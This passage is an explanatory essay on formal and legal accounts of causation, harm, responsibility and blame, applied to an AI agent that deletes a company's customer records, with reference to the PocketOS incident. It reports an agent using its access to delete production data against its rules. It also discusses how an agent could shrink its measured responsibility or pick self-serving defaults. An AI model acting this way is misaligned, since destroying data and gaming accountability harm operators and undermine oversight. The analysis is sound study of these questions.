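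The case is less clear if another job would have removed the lock at 02:03 anyway. The agent's removal then fails the but-for test, although the modified Halpern–Pearl definition still counts it as a cause if we hold fixed that the other job removed nothing. Lewis discusses a similar case, where a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a window with a thick wall in front of it. He thinks we may say that the catch saved the window or that it didn't, depending on whether we take seriously the chance that the ball could have got past the wall. An agent can avoid the choice by reporting both its own removal and the one that was due three minutes later.

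### Two failures at once

In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (Alabama, 1928), a rental company had failed to find or repair a car's bad brakes. The driver never applied them, and the car hit a pedestrian. Repairing the brakes would not have prevented the accident, because the driver would not have applied them, and applying them would not have prevented it either, because they did not work. Neither omission passes the but-for test, but the accident would not have happened if the company had repaired the brakes and the driver had applied them. The court held that the company's failure was not a cause. Wright reports that other courts reached the same conclusion about a hotel that had no fire escape, where the guest never looked for one, and about a fireplace manufacturer that gave inadequate instructions, where the carpenter never read them.

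The pager variant has the same structure, with the agent's silence in place of the driver's failure to brake and the pager outage in place of the bad brakes.

Wright first tried in 1985 to explain the brakes case with the NESS test. He argued that a driver's failure to brake is enough for the accident to happen whatever the state of the brakes, whereas bad brakes matter only if someone tries to use them. The legal scholar David Fischer (not the philosopher cited earlier) was among those who objected that the argument also works in reverse, since bad brakes are enough for the accident to happen whatever the driver does, and a failure to press the pedal matters only if the brakes work. Fischer concluded that none of the tests settles such cases and that courts have to decide them on policy grounds.

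Causal models don't remove this difficulty by themselves. Let B be 1 if the brakes are bad, Q be 1 if the driver presses the pedal, F be 1 if the brakes fail when he presses it, and C be 1 if there is a crash. Liepiņa and colleagues use essentially these equations:

F = B ∧ Q

C = ¬Q ∨ F

Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the driver's failure is a cause, because if we hold F at its actual value of 0 and set Q to 1, there is no crash. The bad brakes are not a cause. But now replace F with X, which is 1 if the driver leaves *working* brakes unused:

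X = ¬Q ∧ ¬B

C = B ∨ X

C has the same value as before for every combination of B and Q, but the verdicts swap. If we hold X at 0 and repair the brakes, there is no crash, so the brakes are a cause and the driver's failure is not.

Wright's later solution gives a reason to prefer the first model. Someone has to try to use a safeguard before its condition can matter. If nobody tries, that failure preempts any effect a later failure could have had. F represents a step in this sequence, the brakes failing when the driver presses the pedal, while X doesn't represent any step in how brakes work.

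Which omission counts as a cause depends on the order in which the safeguard operates, not the order in which people were careless. Fischer had considered a rule that the last omission is the cause, which fits almost all the cases about unused safeguards. But Wright points out that it doesn't fit an example from Hart and Honoré. Two people each have a duty to turn off a separate switch, and a fire will start unless both switches are off. Neither person acts. Neither switch depends on the other, so both omissions are causes, whichever came last. A software equivalent would be a script that stops only if two agents independently send a stop signal.

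| Omission | But-for test | Plain NESS | Modified Halpern–Pearl | Wright's order of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's silence, pager down | Not a cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Pager outage, agent silent | Not a cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Each of two silent agents | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition gives the verdicts in the first two rows only if the model includes a variable for an alarm that the pager fails to deliver. Without that variable, each failure is only part of a cause. Plain NESS treats the two failures alike because it counts each absence as a cause of an outcome not happening when the outcome needs two conditions and both are absent, as Beckers notes.

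Wright allows an exception for people who don't try a safeguard because they know it is broken. If the agent stayed silent because it knew the pager was down, it would have raised the alarm had the pager worked, so the pager outage passes the but-for test. The agent should, if it can, record at the time why it stayed silent, because the reason can change the verdict.

The order of steps isn't always as clear as it is with brakes. If two services each wait for the other before sending an alert, neither step obviously comes first. Even where the rule gives a definite answer, that answer leaves out the other failure. If the agent reports only that its silence caused the loss, the company may retrain the agent and leave the pager broken.

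### Duties to act

Courts avoid most of the selection problem by first asking whether the person had a duty to act. A stranger who could have helped but did not is generally not liable. Babcock, an American lawyer, lists sources of such duties, including a relationship with the victim, voluntarily taking on someone's care, creating the danger, and responsibility for controlling other people's conduct.

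A duty can determine whose failure to act counts as a cause even if the equations don't include it. Liepiņa and colleagues model an Italian case in which parents refused chemotherapy for a child with leukaemia, and the child died. Four of their six definitions count the refusal as a cause. But the model has a variable for the parents' consent and none for anyone else's possible intervention, so the modellers had already chosen whose inaction the definitions could pick out.

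Lawyers disagree about whether an omission in breach of a duty is a cause. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, discusses the legal theorist Andrew Simester, who holds that it can be. Stark replies that Simester needs to explain more fully why the law should treat omissions as causes instead of as a separate ground of responsibility for results. Simester also argues that one person's failure to prevent a harm does not relieve another who caused it. On this view, an agent that deleted the records could not excuse itself by pointing out that no engineer had stopped it.

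The law places these duties on people and companies, so a court would ask what the agent's operator should have done. But Babcock's categories suggest when an agent should regard its silence as a failure. If it scheduled the script, it created the danger. If it told a user that it would monitor the job, it took on that task. If it directs other agents, it has some control over what they do.

An agent's duties come most directly from its instructions. If it has been told to report anything that threatens customer data, it is expected to raise an alarm in response to the alert. Some duties are implicit in the task, as when someone asks an agent to supervise a migration without listing every problem it should report.

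Permissions show what the agent could have done. An agent with no way to contact an engineer could not have raised an alarm, so "if the agent had raised an alarm" describes a different system. But being able to act doesn't create a duty to act. The PocketOS agent had a token that could delete volumes, but that didn't mean it was supposed to delete one. An agent that can stop any process on a server isn't responsible for every process it leaves running.

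The third factor is what the agent noticed or should have noticed. Beebee takes an example from the legal scholar Jane Stapleton, in which a drug has a harmful side effect. The manufacturer's failure to warn was a cause of the injuries if it knew about the side effect or should have found out, but it would be silly to say so if it could not have foreseen it. The agent in the omission variant saw the alert, so its case is easy to judge. In practice, it can be hard to establish whether a language model noticed an alert. A log may show that the alert was in the text the model received, perhaps among thousands of other lines, but not that the model took it into account. This matters less if the model was instructed to check for alerts, because then it should have noticed the alert anyway.

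A verdict based on the agent's duties is only as sound as those duties. If the operator never mentioned alerts, the agent's silence broke no instruction, and on McGrath's account it might not be a cause unless some wider standard applies, such as ordinary care for customers' data. If the operator told the agent to prevent all data loss, nearly every loss it could have prevented counts as one it caused. Language models tend to prefer inaction in written dilemmas, so an agent that chose its own standards might choose ones that required very little of it.

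Rules can also conflict. Suppose the company told the agent to report threats to data, but also not to page anyone between midnight and six unless the service was down. By staying silent, the agent broke the first rule but followed the second. It should state what an alarm would have changed, quote both rules and say who set them. A customer who thinks the night-time rule was reckless can then blame the company for it and still accept the agent's account of how the records were lost.

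## From cause to harm, responsibility and blame

To call the loss of the customer records a harm, and not just an outcome, an agent has to say who is worse off and compared with what.

### Worse off than otherwise

Philosophers most often discuss the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. This account applies the but-for test to a person's welfare, so it has the same problem with preemption. In the preemption variant of the running incident, the company would have been just as badly off by morning without the agent's command, and the records would also have been gone without the script. The account therefore implies that neither the agent nor the script harmed the company, even though it lost its customer records.

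The account also counts too many things as harms. If Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them, Robin is worse off than if he had received them, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. In 2012, the philosopher Ben Bradley concluded that harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with more coherent notions.

In 2022, two groups of researchers tried to repair the notion with causal models. Both represent welfare by a utility, a number that is higher the better off someone is. Let the company's utility be 1 if it has the records in the morning or can restore them, and 0 if it has lost them for good.

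### Comparing with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, keep the comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but whoever asks about harm must name the action to compare with. This default action may be doing nothing, or it may be what a guideline prescribes. The harm is then

h = Σ P(y*) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

Here y is the actual outcome, y* is an outcome that the default action might have had, P(y*) is the probability of y* given everything that happened, and U is the utility. Any y* worse than y adds nothing to the harm.

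Suppose the default action is to send no command. The script would have deleted the records anyway, so both utilities are 0 and the harm is 0. If the script crashes on one night in ten, the harm is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. But if the company's rules required the agent to copy the records before deleting them, the natural default is to copy first. The company could then have restored its data, so the harm is 1.

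Richens and colleagues also offer a version that measures harm along chosen causal paths. In their example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have. They ignore Alice's influence on Eve, so Eve stays idle, as she did in fact, when they imagine Alice not stealing the clubs. The same method holds the script's deletion (SD) at 0, so the records survive if the agent sends nothing, and the harm is 1. They call this the direct harm, and the harm measured along all paths the total harm.

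They think people sometimes mean direct harm and sometimes total harm. Suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob and thereby stops Eve from stealing $2. In a second story, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two stories have the same equations, and in both the direct harm is 1 and the total harm is 0. Direct harm seems the right measure for the theft, and total harm for the shooting.

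### Comparing with a default level of welfare

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. On their account an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

- The utility of the outcome is below a default level d, which is roughly what the person could reasonably expect.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

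In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same authors turn this into an amount. With o as the actual outcome and o′ as the better one,

harm = max(0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o))

and if several alternatives qualify, the largest figure counts.

In the preemption variant, U(o) is 0. Holding SD at 0 and withdrawing the agent's command saves the records, so U(o′) is 1. If the company could expect to keep its records, d is 1 and the harm is min(1, 1) − 0 = 1. The harm stays at 1 however often the script crashes, because the command caused the loss.

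| Account | Comparison | Harm done by the agent's command |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | No command | None |
| Richens and colleagues, total harm | No command | 0 |
| Richens and colleagues, total harm | Copy first, then delete | 1 |
| Richens and colleagues, direct harm | No command, script stays idle | 1 |
| Beckers and colleagues | Company expects to keep its records (d = 1) | 1 |
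| Beckers and colleagues | Company expects nothing (d = 0) | 0 |

Overdetermination is harder for both groups. In the transaction variant, the script would still have deleted the records if the agent had sent nothing. There is no path to block, so the first measure gives 0. The agent's command is only part of a cause under the modified definition, so the second measure gives 0 for the command alone and 1 for the two commands together. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, call this kind of result a responsibility gap, where something bad happens but no individual is responsible because none could have prevented it alone.

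### Disputes over the default

Both proposals need someone to choose a default. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing it and regard this flexibility as an advantage. In one example, Batman is a professional golfer who has bought his caddy, Robin, new clubs at the start of every season. Robin can therefore expect a set, and Batman harms him by keeping them. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where tips are a large part of his income, but probably not in a European country where nobody expects one. Similarly, an agent that doesn't make an extra copy of the records merely fails to benefit the company, unless its operator has promised nightly copies.

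Two parties can also disagree about which alternatives were available. In another of their examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, less badly than hitting the car would have. If the only options were the fence and the other car, the system harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, a term they reserve for cases where the alternative would not have been even worse. Bob replies that the system could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes that third option, the system strictly harmed him. Applying the definition shows that the dispute is over whether alerting Bob was an available option, but it doesn't settle that dispute.

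The two groups have criticised each other's defaults. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the recommended drug to a patient, who then has a severe and very rare allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues answer that people here want to know what the drug did to the patient, so the right comparison is with no treatment. Beckers and colleagues object to that default too, because it implies that a hospital that treated nobody would do no harm.

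The disagreement changes how much harm is counted. Suppose that half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Each leaves 80 per cent alive, but doctors prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues say that treatment 1 harms nobody, and that treatment 2 harms the 10 per cent of patients whom it kills and who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues say that treatment 2 harms all 20 per cent whom it kills, and that treatment 1 harms the 16 per cent who die after it but would have survived with treatment 2 (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16). Both analyses fit the doctors' preference, but saying that treatment 1 harms nobody seems closer to how people talk about a drug that at worst does nothing.

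Using a default level of welfare also has problems. Richens and colleagues imagine that Alice steals money from Bob's account and a colleague replaces it out of pity. Bob ends up with what he expected to have, so the first condition fails and the theft does not count as a harm. The same problem arises for agents, because somebody often repairs the damage. If a hosting company restored the customer records before morning at its own expense, an agent could report that its deletion had harmed nobody.

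They also describe an officer who does not swim out to a drowning soldier. One enemy sharpshooter would have fired if the officer had tried, and another fires because he doesn't, so the soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier. On the rival definition, the officer's decision therefore harmed him, though most people would probably disagree.

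As with the normality ranking, an agent that chooses the default itself could use it as an excuse. It can reduce any harm to zero by choosing a low enough expectation, or by treating whatever it did as standard practice. Reporting the comparison as well as the verdict makes this harder to do. For example, a report could state that the company lost records it was entitled to keep, and would have lost them five minutes later anyway.

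### Degree of responsibility

Halpern and the computer scientist Hana Chockler proposed a way in 2004 to grade an individual's part in an outcome. If C is not a cause of E, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is, the degree is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before E depends on C.

In Halpern's 11–0 election, five voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, so k is 5 and each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, no one has to switch, so each of the six voters in the majority has a degree of 1. In a 1,001–0 election, each voter has a degree of 1/501.

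In the transaction variant, the loss depends on the agent's command once the script's command is withdrawn. Withdrawing it is one change, so the agent has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and so does the script. This measure can assign responsibility to both, even though the earlier measures showed no individual harm, because it uses the older Halpern–Pearl definition.

In the omission variant with the pager down, the agent's silence and the pager outage each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because correcting either one would prevent the harm only if the other were corrected too. The script has a degree of 1.

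For preemption, the agent's degree of responsibility depends on what counts as normal. If we can hold fixed that the script deleted nothing, no changes are needed and the agent's degree is 1. But that scenario may be too abnormal to count, as Halpern allows that Billy's miss may be. We would then have to suppose that the script never ran, which is one change, and the agent's degree would fall to 1/2. The script's degree is 0 in either case.

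The six voters in the 6–5 election have degrees of responsibility that add up to 6, so a court could not use these numbers as shares to divide a bill. That would take a method such as the Shapley value, which splits a fixed total. Halpern himself calls the definition naive. It ignores the size of each contribution. If one voter controls 1,000 votes and can split them, and another has a single vote for the same candidate, the second still has a degree of 1/2. He suggests variants that give the voters weights, count how many different changes would make a vote decisive, or use 1/2ᵏ so that responsibility falls faster. Finding out which variant matches people's own ratings would take experiments.

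### Blame and what the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern calculate an agent's degree of responsibility by taking the facts as given. To calculate blame, they average this degree over the situations the agent thought possible before it acted, weighting each by its probability.

Suppose that before sending its command, the agent assigns a probability of 0.95 that the command will reach only a test copy, 0.04 that the command alone will delete the customer records, and 0.01 that the command and the script will both delete them. Its degree of responsibility for the loss would be 0, 1 and 1/2 in these situations, so its degree of blame is 0.04 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.045. Now suppose the agent did not read the documentation, which shows that the command almost certainly reaches the real records. If a careful reader would have assigned a probability of 0.9 that the command alone would delete them and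 0.1 that it would reach only a test copy, the degree of blame is 0.9. The formula works with either set of probabilities, and someone has to decide which to use.

An agent can cause a harm without being to blame for it. If the documentation wrongly described the real database as a test copy, and the agent had no reason to doubt it, its command still caused the loss. The agent's degree of responsibility is 1, but its degree of blame is 0.

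An agent can also have some degree of blame for a harm it did not cause. Halpern describes a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Or suppose the script deletes the customer records at 01:55. At 02:00 the agent, which believes the records are still there and has no permission to delete them, sends its delete command and finds nothing. It caused no loss, but its degree of blame is close to 1. An agent that reported only harms it had caused would omit this attempt, though its operator would want to know about it.

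To work out its blame, an agent has to reconstruct what it knew before it acted and average its degree of responsibility using the probabilities it would have assigned then. If it uses its beliefs after reading the log, when it already knows what happened, the average is just its degree of responsibility.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define blameworthiness differently. They ask how much more likely the action a made the outcome than an alternative a′ would have:

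δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))

They then reduce δ if the alternative would have cost more. If the extra cost is c, they multiply δ by (N − c)/N, where N is a number larger than any of the costs. A larger N makes cost matter less. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest result among all the alternatives. This explains why we don't usually blame people for failing to save a stranger when they would have had to give up their own lives to do it.

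The two measures give different results when the agent knows about the backup. Suppose the agent knows at 02:00 that the script will delete the records. If the agent can only delete them itself or do nothing, the loss is certain either way, so δ is 0 and the agent is not blameworthy for the loss. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives 1, as long as we may hold the script's inaction fixed, because the agent knows that its command will be the actual cause. But if the agent could also have raised an alarm that would have saved the records, δ is 1. If waking an engineer has an extra cost of 2 and N is 10, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.8.

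Blame is also hard to assign in groups. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. If each rightly expects the others to overfish, his own restraint would have changed almost nothing, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness, while the group as a whole has a degree close to 1. The authors find this "somewhat disconcerting" and suggest that degrees of responsibility could help divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the details open.

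They also define intention. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome by an action if, were that outcome going to happen anyway, some other action would have been at least as good. For example, Louis plants a bomb to kill his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, and Sibella is sitting at the same table. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would not plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it, so her death is a side effect.

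If the PocketOS agent's own account is accurate, it wanted to fix a credential mismatch. It would have had the same reason to send the delete request if the production data were going to be lost anyway, so on this definition it did not intend the loss. Lack of intent is a poor excuse for not checking, and it does not make the agent less blameworthy, because blameworthiness does not depend on intention.

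Blame and intention both depend on what the agent believed, which outsiders may be unable to establish. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) treat an AI system as if it chose its actions using an internal causal model. They prove that observers cannot work out from its behaviour alone how much harm it believes its decisions cause, because different internal models can produce the same behaviour. This holds even if the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where people observe it. A log of commands is a record of behaviour, so it cannot by itself show how much harm the agent believed it was causing.

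### Planning with harm and responsibility in mind

An agent can use these measures before it acts as well as afterwards. Richens and colleagues show that an action's expected utility, minus that of the default action, equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that only maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. To change this, they subtract a penalty and maximise

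V = U − λh

where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm.

Penalising harm differs from avoiding risk. In their example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of about $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, and Alice may lose $2,000 instead of $100. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never makes the $10 trade, and if it is cautious enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment, because it treats ordinary market swings as though it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return.

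Penalising harm can reduce the benefit only slightly. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, Richens and colleagues found that a dose slightly below the most effective one cut the expected harm by 90 per cent and the benefit by only 2 per cent.

Their main theorem concerns objectives that score an action using only the circumstances, the action itself and the outcome, as ordinary reward functions do. They call an action strictly harmful if another action would bring at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They prove that pursuing any such objective can lead to strictly harmful actions after some change in how actions affect outcomes, even if the system retrains in the new conditions. They assume that the user cares at least somewhat about outcomes and that the system has at least two options besides the default.

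For example, a designer could make a system prefer treatment 1 by penalising deaths after treatment 2 more heavily. If the disease then changed so that treatment 1 killed some patients and treatment 2 was at worst useless, but survival rates stayed the same, the extra penalty would push the system towards treatment 1, which would now be the more harmful one.

The theorem shows that a damaging change exists, but not that one is likely. The harm-penalised objective avoids this result because Richens and colleagues calculate the harm from a correct causal model of the new conditions. An agent with a wrong model, like the one at PocketOS, is not guaranteed to avoid it.

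The choice of default also affects plans. Beckers and colleagues compare a drug that keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5) with surgery that usually cures the patient completely (utility 1) but has a small probability p of killing them (utility 0). If the patient expects full health, the drug does a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is better. If the patient is used to the drug and expects only 0.5, the drug does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so the drug is better. An agent deciding whether to replace a slow but reliable database faces much the same choice.

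Other researchers have built harm or causation into working systems. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) presents a system that gives a human expert a shortlist of answers and keeps the average harm below a limit the user sets. The shortlist causes harm when it leads the expert to a wrong answer in a case they would have gotten right alone. Nobody can observe the expert's answers to the same case both with and without the shortlist, so the system can only estimate or bound the harm under certain assumptions.

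Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, use a formal version of the NESS test in a supervisor program meant to keep an agent's actions within moral rules. They warn against comparing the state of the world before and after an action and attributing every difference to the action. If a hitman shoots someone on the track just before an agent diverts a trolley, this comparison would make the agent appear to have caused the death. An agent that compared two snapshots of a database would make the same mistake if another program had changed the database between them.

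Recent work makes responsibility a factor in how agents plan. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) measures how much one agent's movement reduces the movements available to others. In one demonstration, an agent picks the acceleration that restricts the others least on average while avoiding collisions. Most accelerations leave some agents more room and others less, so the choice depends on how the planner combines these effects. The demonstration assumes that the agent predicts everyone else's movements correctly.

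*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies agents that weigh expected reward against the responsibility they may incur, in settings where outcomes depend partly on chance. It adds degrees of responsibility to a formal logic for describing what such agents can achieve, but does not claim to be a definitive account of responsibility.

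An agent would be dangerous if its only aim were to minimise its responsibility. Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, an agent that deletes the records alone has a degree of responsibility of 1. If it gets nine other agents to send the same command at the same moment, and any one command would have been enough, its degree for that command falls to 1/10, but the records are still lost. A penalty on harm to the company avoids this particular loophole only if it counts what the ten agents do together.

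## How people judge the same cases

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, an agent that deletes the customer records at the same moment as nine others has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. Experiments can test whether the company's customers would agree, and psychologists and legal scholars have asked ordinary people to judge many such cases. An agent that reports to people needs to know the results, because its readers will understand "caused" in the sense they normally use.

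### When either cause would have been enough

In *Ordinary Causation*, Macleod (2019) tested whether ordinary people take "because of" to require but-for causation, as the US Supreme Court did in *Burrage*. He surveyed a nationally representative sample of nearly 1,500 people eligible for jury service. Marcia McCormick describes the design in her review for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship. Each participant read one short story based on a court case. In one story, an employer dismisses a worker partly because of age and partly for another reason. Macleod wrote four versions, in which age was necessary and sufficient for the dismissal, only necessary, only sufficient, or neither. He then asked whether the employer had dismissed the worker "because of" age.

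A sizeable majority said the worker lost the job because of age, even when the worker would have lost it anyway and even when age would not have been enough by itself. Whether age was sufficient affected the answers much more than whether it was necessary. Most answers fitted the "substantial factor" test from the merged-fires cases. The minority were just as confident as the majority that theirs was the only correct reading.

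In the transaction variant of the running incident, the agent's command was sufficient for the loss but not necessary, because the script would have deleted the records anyway. If Macleod's results carry over, most of the agent's readers would disagree if it denied causing the loss for that reason. The results may not carry over, because his stories involve two motives behind one decision rather than two separate deletions.

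Spellman and Kincannon (2001), in *The Relation between Counterfactual ("But for") and Causal Reasoning*, reviewed research on cases where each of several causes was enough to produce the outcome, and concluded that people cannot be basing all their causal judgments on the but-for test. They also found that making a but-for judgment can affect people's later causal judgments. An agent that opens its report with "the records would have been lost anyway" may therefore influence how readers judge its command before they learn what the command did.

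Experts sometimes reason about real cases in the same way. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a man who was aiming a gun at them. The post-mortem listed all three critical wounds as causes of death, even though each could have killed him on its own and so no single shot passes the but-for test.

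Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the three shots together are the cause and each shot is only a part of it. *Plural Causes* presents evidence that people choosing the main cause of an outcome can also pick several events jointly, so an agent can probably write "my command and the script together caused the loss" without confusing anyone.

### Sharing responsibility in a group

Lagnado and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that tested Chockler and Halpern's formula for responsibility, 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of changes needed to make a person's act decisive. Four players each estimated how many triangles a complicated figure contained. The team won under one rule if at least one player was exactly right, and lost under another if anyone was wrong by more than two. Participants then rated each player's responsibility from 0 to 10.

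When several players had each done enough alone to win or lose the game, participants gave each less credit or blame, roughly as the formula predicts. But they also put more blame on a player who was wrong by four than on one who was wrong by three, although either error was enough to lose. By analogy, people might blame an agent more for deleting a million rows than for deleting a thousand, even if losing a thousand would have done the same damage.

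Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) tested whether blame drops only because people divide a fixed amount of it among everyone who failed. They used a game in which a team of four players, A to D, wins if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does. Suppose A, B and D fail and only C succeeds. A's performance would become decisive with one change, D succeeding, so A's degree of responsibility for the defeat is 1/2. Now suppose A, C and D fail and only B succeeds. Making A decisive would take three changes, with C and D succeeding and B failing, so A's degree is 1/4. Three players fail in both cases, so dividing blame equally would give A the same share each time. Participants instead blamed A more in the first case, as the formula predicts.

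The formula did not predict every judgment. When all four players failed, two changes would have been enough to make any one of them decisive, so the formula predicted equal blame. Participants instead blamed C and D more than A and B. The team needed both C and D to win, but only one of A and B.

The formula also doesn't account for bystanders feeling less responsible when others could help. If ten people watch an attack that any one of them could have stopped, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. Lagnado and colleagues explain the weaker feeling of responsibility by adding *criticality*, which is how important a person's contribution looks before anybody acts. In their simplest version, someone whose success is essential has a criticality of 1, and n people who can substitute for each other have 1/n each.

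In an online experiment, 40 people rated how critical a player was in various team structures, and later how responsible the player was for the result. The simple rule had a correlation of 0.97 with the criticality ratings, compared with 0.62 for a rival rule based on the probability that the player's performance would be decisive. The rival rule goes wrong when everybody has to succeed. If each of four players has an even chance of succeeding, the probability that a given player is decisive is (1/2)³ = 1/8, whether the team needs all four to succeed or only one. But people rate a player as far more critical when the team needs all four.

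In the omission variant, readers would probably hold an agent more responsible for staying silent if it was the only one watching for alerts than if nine others were watching too, even though one alarm from any agent would have saved the records in either case.

### Imagining what would have happened

Some of the best evidence that people do use counterfactuals comes from films of colliding balls. In *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgment*, Gerstenberg and colleagues showed participants pairs of collisions in which the same thing happened, but something different would have happened without the collision. For instance, one ball knocks another through a gate that the second ball would have missed, or through a gate that it was going to enter anyway. Participants' causal judgments differed greatly within the pairs, so they could not have been judging only by what they saw.

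The researchers' explanation is that people imagine how the scene would have unfolded without the candidate cause. *Causal Reasoning*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that when people judge collisions, their eyes go beyond the balls' actual movements in a way that suggests they are simulating the alternative. Besides the but-for question, the model includes whether the cause affected *how* the outcome came about, whether it was sufficient, and whether it would still have worked if the circumstances had been slightly different. These additions let the model count Suzy's throw as a cause even though Billy's rock was about to break the bottle.

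People are good at predicting where a ball will roll, but few have such good intuitions about databases. Readers of an incident report will therefore mostly depend on the agent to tell them what would have happened if it had acted differently.

The order of events also affects which ones people see as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* (2025) describes a study in which Barbara Spellman told participants about two players who would win $1,000 if their coin tosses matched. The tosses didn't match. Participants considered the second player's toss more of a cause of the loss when it came after the first than when the two players tossed together, probably because the first toss left the chance of a match at 1/2 and the second reduced it to 0. The PocketOS data loss required a token and an interface that had existed for some time, as well as a request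 that took seconds. Based on this study, people would tend to pick out the request as the cause.

### When somebody breaks a rule

In the best-known experiment on rules and causes, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Benjamin Fraser asked people about a university department that keeps a supply of pens. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and a professor each take one of the last two pens, and soon afterwards someone needs a pen and can't find one. Either of them could have prevented the problem by leaving a pen behind, so both acts pass the but-for test. Still, people tend to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not.

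In *Causal superseding*, by Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues, participants also rated one person as less of a cause of an outcome when someone else had broken a rule. The paper is named after a legal doctrine under which a later wrongful act can displace an earlier one as the cause. Participants gave these lower ratings even when the outcome was neither good nor bad, and even when the rule had nothing to do with morality, but only when the outcome needed both people's acts.

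Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, proposed a formula that explains these effects and predicted a new one. They suggest that people imagine alternatives at random but imagine normal events more often than abnormal ones. Let p be the probability of imagining that the candidate cause C happens. When people imagine that C does not happen, they check whether it was necessary. When they imagine that it does, they check whether it would have been sufficient as other things varied. The strength of C as a cause is then

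(1 − p) × necessity + p × sufficiency

Suppose an outcome needs both C, which people imagine happening with probability p, and another event, which they imagine happening with probability q. C's necessity is then 1 and its sufficiency is q. Weighting necessity by 1 − p and sufficiency by p gives C a strength of (1 − p) + pq, or 1 − p(1 − q). As C becomes less normal, p falls and C's strength rises. As the other event becomes less normal, q falls and so does C's strength, which is the superseding effect.

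If either event would have been enough, C has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, so its strength is p. Breaking a rule lowers p, so it should make someone look like *less* of a cause. This prediction was new, and two studies confirmed it.

The lock and transaction variants of the running incident show both effects. Suppose the agent's action has probability p = 0.9 if the company's rules allowed it and 0.1 if they did not, and the script's probability is 0.8. These numbers are invented, but the directions of change follow from the formula.

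| Variant | Event | Strength if the agent's action was allowed | Strength if it broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock removed, both needed | Agent's action | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Lock removed, both needed | Script | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| One transaction, either enough | Agent's action | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| One transaction, either enough | Script | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The formula also implies that breaking a rule raises a person's rating more when the other person has also broken one. Later experiments confirmed this, with about 1,000 people judging breaches of moral rules and 3,000 judging malfunctions.

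Superseding may help explain reactions to the PocketOS deletion. The agent's confession that it had broken its rules is likely to make readers see the agent as more of a cause, and the token and the interface as less of one, although the confession doesn't change what the loss depended on.

### Failures to act

People are generally more likely to see an action as a cause than to see an omission as one. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) summarises several studies in which one person acted and another did not. Participants were more likely to judge that the person who acted was a cause.

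Paul Henne and colleagues found in 2017 that people are more likely to pick out an omission as a cause if it violates a norm, much as they are with actions. This fits McGrath's account of which omissions are causes.

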